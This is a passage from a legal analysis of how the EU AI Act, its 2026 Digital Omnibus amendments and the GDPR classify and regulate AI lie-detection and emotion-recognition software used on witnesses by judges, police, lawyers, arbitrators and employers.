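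It is less clear whether lie detection counts as emotion recognition. The definition covers intentions, and a liar intends to deceive, so it arguably includes every lie detector that reads faces or voices. But Annex III lists lie detectors separately, for the police and for migration authorities. Those entries would add very little if all lie detectors were already emotion recognition systems, because emotion recognition is high-risk whoever uses it.

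In the draft, the Commission leans towards separating lie detectors from emotion recognition systems. It says lie detectors serve "a different purpose" because they infer deception, while emotion recognition systems infer states such as sadness or anger. It accepts that the two overlap where a program treats an emotion, such as fear, as a sign of lying. This explanation does not address the words "or intentions" in the definition, which seem to cover an intention to deceive. The Court of Justice could reasonably decide either way, because the wording of the definition favours including lie detectors but the structure of Annex III favours leaving them out. The hardest case would be a system like Silent Talker, which classified movements directly as deceptive without identifying any emotion.

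Renaming a deception score a stress score should not take software outside emotion recognition if customers use it to judge whether to believe a witness. The draft does exclude software that monitors police officers' fatigue or stress, but that example concerns occupational health.

### One program, six uses

Suppose a company sells a program that scores each answer in a video for deception. Based on the draft guidelines, the table shows how the Act would treat six uses of the program.

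| Use | Provision | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge scores a witness | Annex III, point 8(a); also 1(c) if it infers emotions | High-risk | The wording may require help with the law as well as the facts |
| Police score a suspect or witness | Points 6(b) and 6(c); also 1(c) if it infers emotions | High-risk, with no exemption | Software that flags a changed tone but draws no conclusion |
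| A party's lawyer scores the other side's witness | Point 1(c) only | High-risk if a lie counts as an emotion or intention | Otherwise no high-risk duties at all |
| An arbitral tribunal scores a witness | Point 8(a); also 1(c) if it infers emotions | High-risk | Tribunals set up for a single dispute |
| An employer questions staff | Article 5(1)(f) | Banned if it infers emotions | The ban does not mention intentions |
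| Someone analyses only the transcript | Point 8(a) for judges, 6(b) or 6(c) for police | High-risk for judges and police | No high-risk duties for lawyers |

Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and the law, and to apply the law to the facts. The draft has no example of a judge scoring a witness's face, but it describes a program that checks a draft judgment for factual questions the judge has overlooked. That program is exempt from the high-risk rules only if, among other things, it "does not assess credibility", whereas a deception score does assess a witness's credibility.

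The company could not avoid the rules by pointing out that the judge makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that do minor work, such as sorting files or improving the style of a finished text, but it never exempts *profiling*, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's reliability or behaviour.

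Annex III uses the word "and" to join interpreting the facts and the law to applying the law. A vendor could therefore argue that, read literally, it does not cover a lie detector, which helps only with the facts. The European Commission reads the tasks as alternatives, which is sensible because otherwise a program could decide whom to believe without being high-risk. The draft also extends point 8(a) to some court-appointed experts, if they work on the court's instructions and under its control.

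The draft is much more explicit about police use. Point 6(b) covers "polygraphs or similar tools", and the Commission counts software that interprets micro-expressions, body language or speech cues as similar. Its examples, also published on its AI Act help site, include systems that analyse micro-expressions to judge a suspect's answers during an interrogation and systems that track the suspect's eyes and pupils. Neither system qualifies for the exemption for minor tasks, because both play a role in decisions and profiling.

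Point 6(c) covers software that evaluates the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. It includes software that judges a witness's credibility by whether their statements are consistent, match verified facts and come from someone whose earlier information was accurate. These are better grounds for belief than a facial expression, but the Act still classes the software as high-risk. The rules for police generally apply to prosecutors too.

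Some software transcribes a police interview and flags changes in pitch or speed without assessing honesty. The Commission places this software outside point 6(b), though it warns that it may still count as emotion recognition. The distinction seems weak, since an officer who sees a flag beside an answer will probably use it to judge the speaker's honesty.

Listing a use in Annex III doesn't make it lawful. The entries for biometrics and law enforcement apply only as far as other EU or national law permits the use. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, for instance, ruled in 1998 that the polygraph was completely unsuitable as evidence in criminal trials, and the AI Act does not overturn that ruling.

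In alternative dispute resolution, whether a lie detector is high-risk depends on whether the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects. An arbitral tribunal's lie detector would be high-risk because an award normally binds the parties. A mediator's usually would not be, because mediation normally ends in a voluntary agreement. The Commission's list of dispute-resolution bodies mentions arbitration institutions, but many tribunals consist of arbitrators whom the parties chose for one dispute, sometimes without any institution. The rule's purpose suggests that it should cover these tribunals too. In EU consumer disputes, 2025 amendments to a separate directive also entitle the parties to know about automated decision-making and to request human review.

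Employers face the strictest rule. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer investigating missing money could not rely on the safety exception, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit it to protecting life and health and specifically exclude protecting property from theft or fraud.

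The definition of emotion recognition mentions both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. An employer could therefore argue that a program that infers only deception is lawful. Even if this argument succeeded, the program would probably be high-risk under point 4(b), which covers software that evaluates workers' behaviour.

The ban could also affect witness preparation. If an employer's lawyers used software to identify an employee's dominant emotions in a practice interview, they might be inferring emotions in the workplace. They could argue that the interview concerns a court case and not the job, but this argument is weak if the employer sees the results, since they could affect how it treats the employee.

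### Transcripts and chatbots

A program that reads only a transcript can't be an emotion recognition system, because it uses no biometric data. For software used by judges, the European Commission distinguishes recording what a witness said from evaluating it. A court can use software to transcribe a hearing, separate the speakers and find where they discussed a topic without triggering the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties could apply if the software also selects the key arguments or evaluates the testimony for the judge.

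The Commission accepts that transcription errors may affect people's rights, but does not think this makes transcription high-risk. This is understandable, because otherwise almost any office software in a courthouse would be high-risk. But if transcription software drops the word "not" from an answer, a second program that looks for contradictions may report that the witness has changed their story. The draft partly addresses this by treating linked programs as one system when their combined output influences a decision.

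The Act's biometric definition of emotion recognition excludes words, which accounted for nearly all the success of the automatic system that Şen and colleagues built. A lawyer who bought a text-only version of that system would have no high-risk duties, although a witness it wrongly flagged would be in much the same position as one misjudged from video.

Classification under the Act depends on the purpose that a system's maker intends. However, a judge could paste testimony into a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether the witness is lying, a use its maker may never have intended. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. A court that did this regularly could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

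### The gap for lawyers' tools

The draft guidelines place software for parties, their lawyers and the experts they hire outside point 8(a), because these people do not act on the court's behalf. The European Commission gives the example of ordinary office software that helps lawyers submit documents to a court. The exclusion makes sense for that software, but much less sense for software that measures an opposing witness's face.

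Points 6(b) and 6(c) do not apply either, unless the lawyer is working for the police or prosecutors. The remaining point, 1(c), covers emotion recognition by any user. Whether the Act regulates a lawyer's lie detector therefore depends almost entirely on whether lying counts as an emotion or intention.

The Act would classify the commercial products described earlier differently if their makers sold them in the EU. REACT would be high-risk because it reports a witness's dominant emotions. Wexler would not be, because it compares answers with documents. TruthOrLie might also avoid the high-risk category if the courts accept the Commission's distinction between deception and emotion. The rules for REACT, which helps nervous witnesses prepare, could then be stricter than those for TruthOrLie, which a lawyer can use to judge whether the other side's witness is lying.

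Deposition Insights+ is harder to classify because Lexitas is more cautious when it describes the scores than when it advertises them. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes what the company claims in its advertising, so the promise to evaluate credibility would be part of that purpose.

A lawyer's score could also reach the judge, for example if a party's expert runs the program and puts the result in a report. Point 8(a) does not apply because the judge has not used the system, but the score may influence the judgment as much as if the court had bought the software. Only national rules of evidence could keep the score out, and judges in many EU countries may weigh evidence freely, without a separate reliability hearing like the one that excluded Lorne Semrau's brain scans.

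It is reasonable to treat lawyers more leniently than judges, because a judge can send someone to prison, while a lawyer who trusts a bad score can usually only ask another question, and the other side can object. But the witness has no more choice about being analysed by a lawyer than by a judge. The Commission could close much of the gap by confirming in its final guidelines that an intention to deceive counts as an intention, although transcript analysis would still not be covered.

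### What the high-risk rules require

The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Its instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. This information is close to what a party needs to challenge a score, but the Act gives the opposing party no right to the instructions, which go to the customer, or to the technical documentation, which goes to regulators on request. The party would have to ask a judge to order disclosure, but the company could no longer reply that it had never measured its error rates.

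The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so much of its practical effect on lie detection depends on how regulators interpret that word. One regulator could decide that a program that is about 60% accurate, as recent systems are, is never appropriate for judging a person's honesty, which would amount to a ban. Another might accept the same program because the company had stated its error rates honestly.

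Under the Act, a company selling emotion recognition generally needs an outside assessment unless it follows official technical standards, but a company selling the police a lie detector that falls only under point 6(b) assesses itself, even though the detector's mistakes could contribute to a wrongful arrest. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and that it covered quality management.

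Customers must follow the system's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. Courts and police forces must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, but a private law firm would not normally have to. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a questionnaire for this assessment.

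The system's design must help its overseer stay aware of the danger of trusting it too much. A warning may not achieve much, because people who paid for predictions in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment readily accepted accusations.

### Notice and explanation

Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. This rule, in Article 50(3), covers lawyers as well as public authorities. It has applied since 2 August 2026 because the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules but not its main transparency duties, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidance on these duties on 20 July.

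The rule has an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards. This could allow the police to analyse a suspect's emotions secretly if national law permitted it. But the exception doesn't list prosecuting crime, whereas a neighbouring exception for chatbots does. A witness at a criminal trial therefore has a good argument that the court or prosecutor must tell them about the software.

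A second notice rule, in Article 26(11), will apply to high-risk systems that help to make decisions about people. It covers a lie detector used by a judge even if lying does not count as an emotion under the Act. For police systems, the Act refers instead to the general information rules in EU data-protection law for law enforcement.

Neither rule helps a witness if a lawyer uses a program that does not count as emotion recognition and is not on the high-risk list. The lawyer could run video of a hearing through such a program without telling anyone and still comply with the AI Act.

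Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision based on a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever made the decision then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A defendant convicted partly because software supported the main prosecution witness would have a strong claim. A witness whom the court disbelieved might have none, because the court rules only on the parties' rights. A lawyer's choice of questions would hardly ever count as such a decision.

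An explanation under Article 86 also covers much less than a party would need for a proper challenge. A judge who doesn't know how often the program flags honest people could still explain that the score was one of several reasons for disbelieving the witness.

### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The delay in producing technical standards was one of the reasons. The main dates for witness analysis are:

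| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a police force that uses a lie detector in interrogations. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it too is unlikely to be much use before then.

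*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market. A private company's system becomes subject to the full rules only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore gain by launching an app for lawyers before December 2027, though it would lose the advantage if it replaced the underlying model, as AI companies often do.

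### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers a lawyer's use of a lie detector whether or not lying counts as an emotion under the AI Act. A firm that analyses a recording of a witness is processing personal data, so it needs a legal basis and must process the data fairly. Consent would rarely work, because it must be freely given, and a witness may have been summoned or may work for the party asking for it. The firm would more likely claim a legitimate interest in preparing its case, which it would have to weigh against the witness's rights. That claim is weaker if the program is often wrong, because the firm then gains little to justify the intrusion.

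Hungary's data-protection authority has shown that these rules can be effective. In 2022 it fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, for using AI to detect emotions in customers' recorded calls. The authority rejected the bank's claim of legitimate interest and found that it had not properly informed its customers. A witness is less free to leave a cross-examination than a bank customer is to end a call, although a court case is a more serious reason for processing someone's data.

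The GDPR places biometric data, such as facial measurements, in its most protected category only when someone uses them to identify a person. A program that scores an already identified witness does not use them for that purpose. The stricter rules could still apply if the measurements revealed a health condition, such as a tremor, but they have an exception for legal claims and for courts acting in their judicial capacity.

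Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A judge who also considers the documents and the other witnesses is not making such a decision. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A vendor might therefore come under Article 22 if judges almost always followed its scores, but proving how much a judge relied on a score would be difficult.

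Enforcement is also weaker in court because ordinary data-protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in a judicial role. This protects judges' independence but leaves most complaints to appeals and internal supervision. A separate directive requires the police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects and witnesses, and between facts and personal assessments. A police file should therefore not record "the witness lied" as a fact when the only basis is an automated score.

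### International guidance for courts

International guidance on AI in courts is mostly too general to settle whether a judge may use a lie detector. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a body of the 46-country Council of Europe, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018. Its five principles cover fundamental rights, discrimination, the quality and security of data, transparency and user control. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, issued guidelines for courts and tribunals in 2025 with 15 principles, including accuracy, explainability and human oversight. No principle in either text is specific to reading witnesses' faces or voices.

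A court could still apply general principles such as explainability and accuracy. A program whose scores can't be explained and are only slightly better than guessing would have difficulty meeting them. But a vendor could answer that a judge oversees the program and that its error rates are public. The principles alone don't determine which argument should prevail.

The Council of Europe has been more specific about uses outside the courtroom. In its 2021 guidelines on facial recognition, it called for a ban on using emotion recognition in decisions about hiring, insurance or education. The passage does not mention testimony, although misreading someone's face could do them more harm in a criminal court than in a job interview.

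### Ban or regulate?

In 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities recommended banning AI that infers emotions, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as health and research. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The final AI Act kept only the bans for workplaces and education.

Supporters of a ban think better documentation would not help because the method itself is the problem. If faces do not reliably reveal lies, the program will still label honest people as liars, even if the company keeps perfect records and trains its customers well. Supporters also worry that regulation makes a product look trustworthy. A police officer might take a lie detector's official approval as evidence that it works, when the approval may only confirm that the company followed the required procedures.

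Supporters of regulated use can reply that the Act would make a company measure and report its program's mistakes, which nobody does for officers and judges who read faces. The European Commission also presents the high-risk category as a way to build trust in AI and encourage its adoption, not as a step towards prohibition. A ban might discourage work on a system that eventually does better than people.

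Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real". Her argument is about AI in general and is stronger for products with proven benefits than for lie detectors.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a ban on using lie-detector scores against witnesses could keep that exemption. Researchers could go on testing programs on recordings from closed cases, and legislators could lift the ban if a program did well. The need for research is therefore not a strong reason to allow lie detectors in real cases.

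The current law is hard to defend as a consistent policy. An employer who suspects a cashier of theft may not use software to infer the cashier's emotions, but once the employer reports the theft, the police may do so if national law allows it. EU lawmakers justified the workplace ban partly by the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The European Commission says law enforcement also involves "a significant degree of power imbalance", and the police have the power to arrest the cashier. The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs to change.
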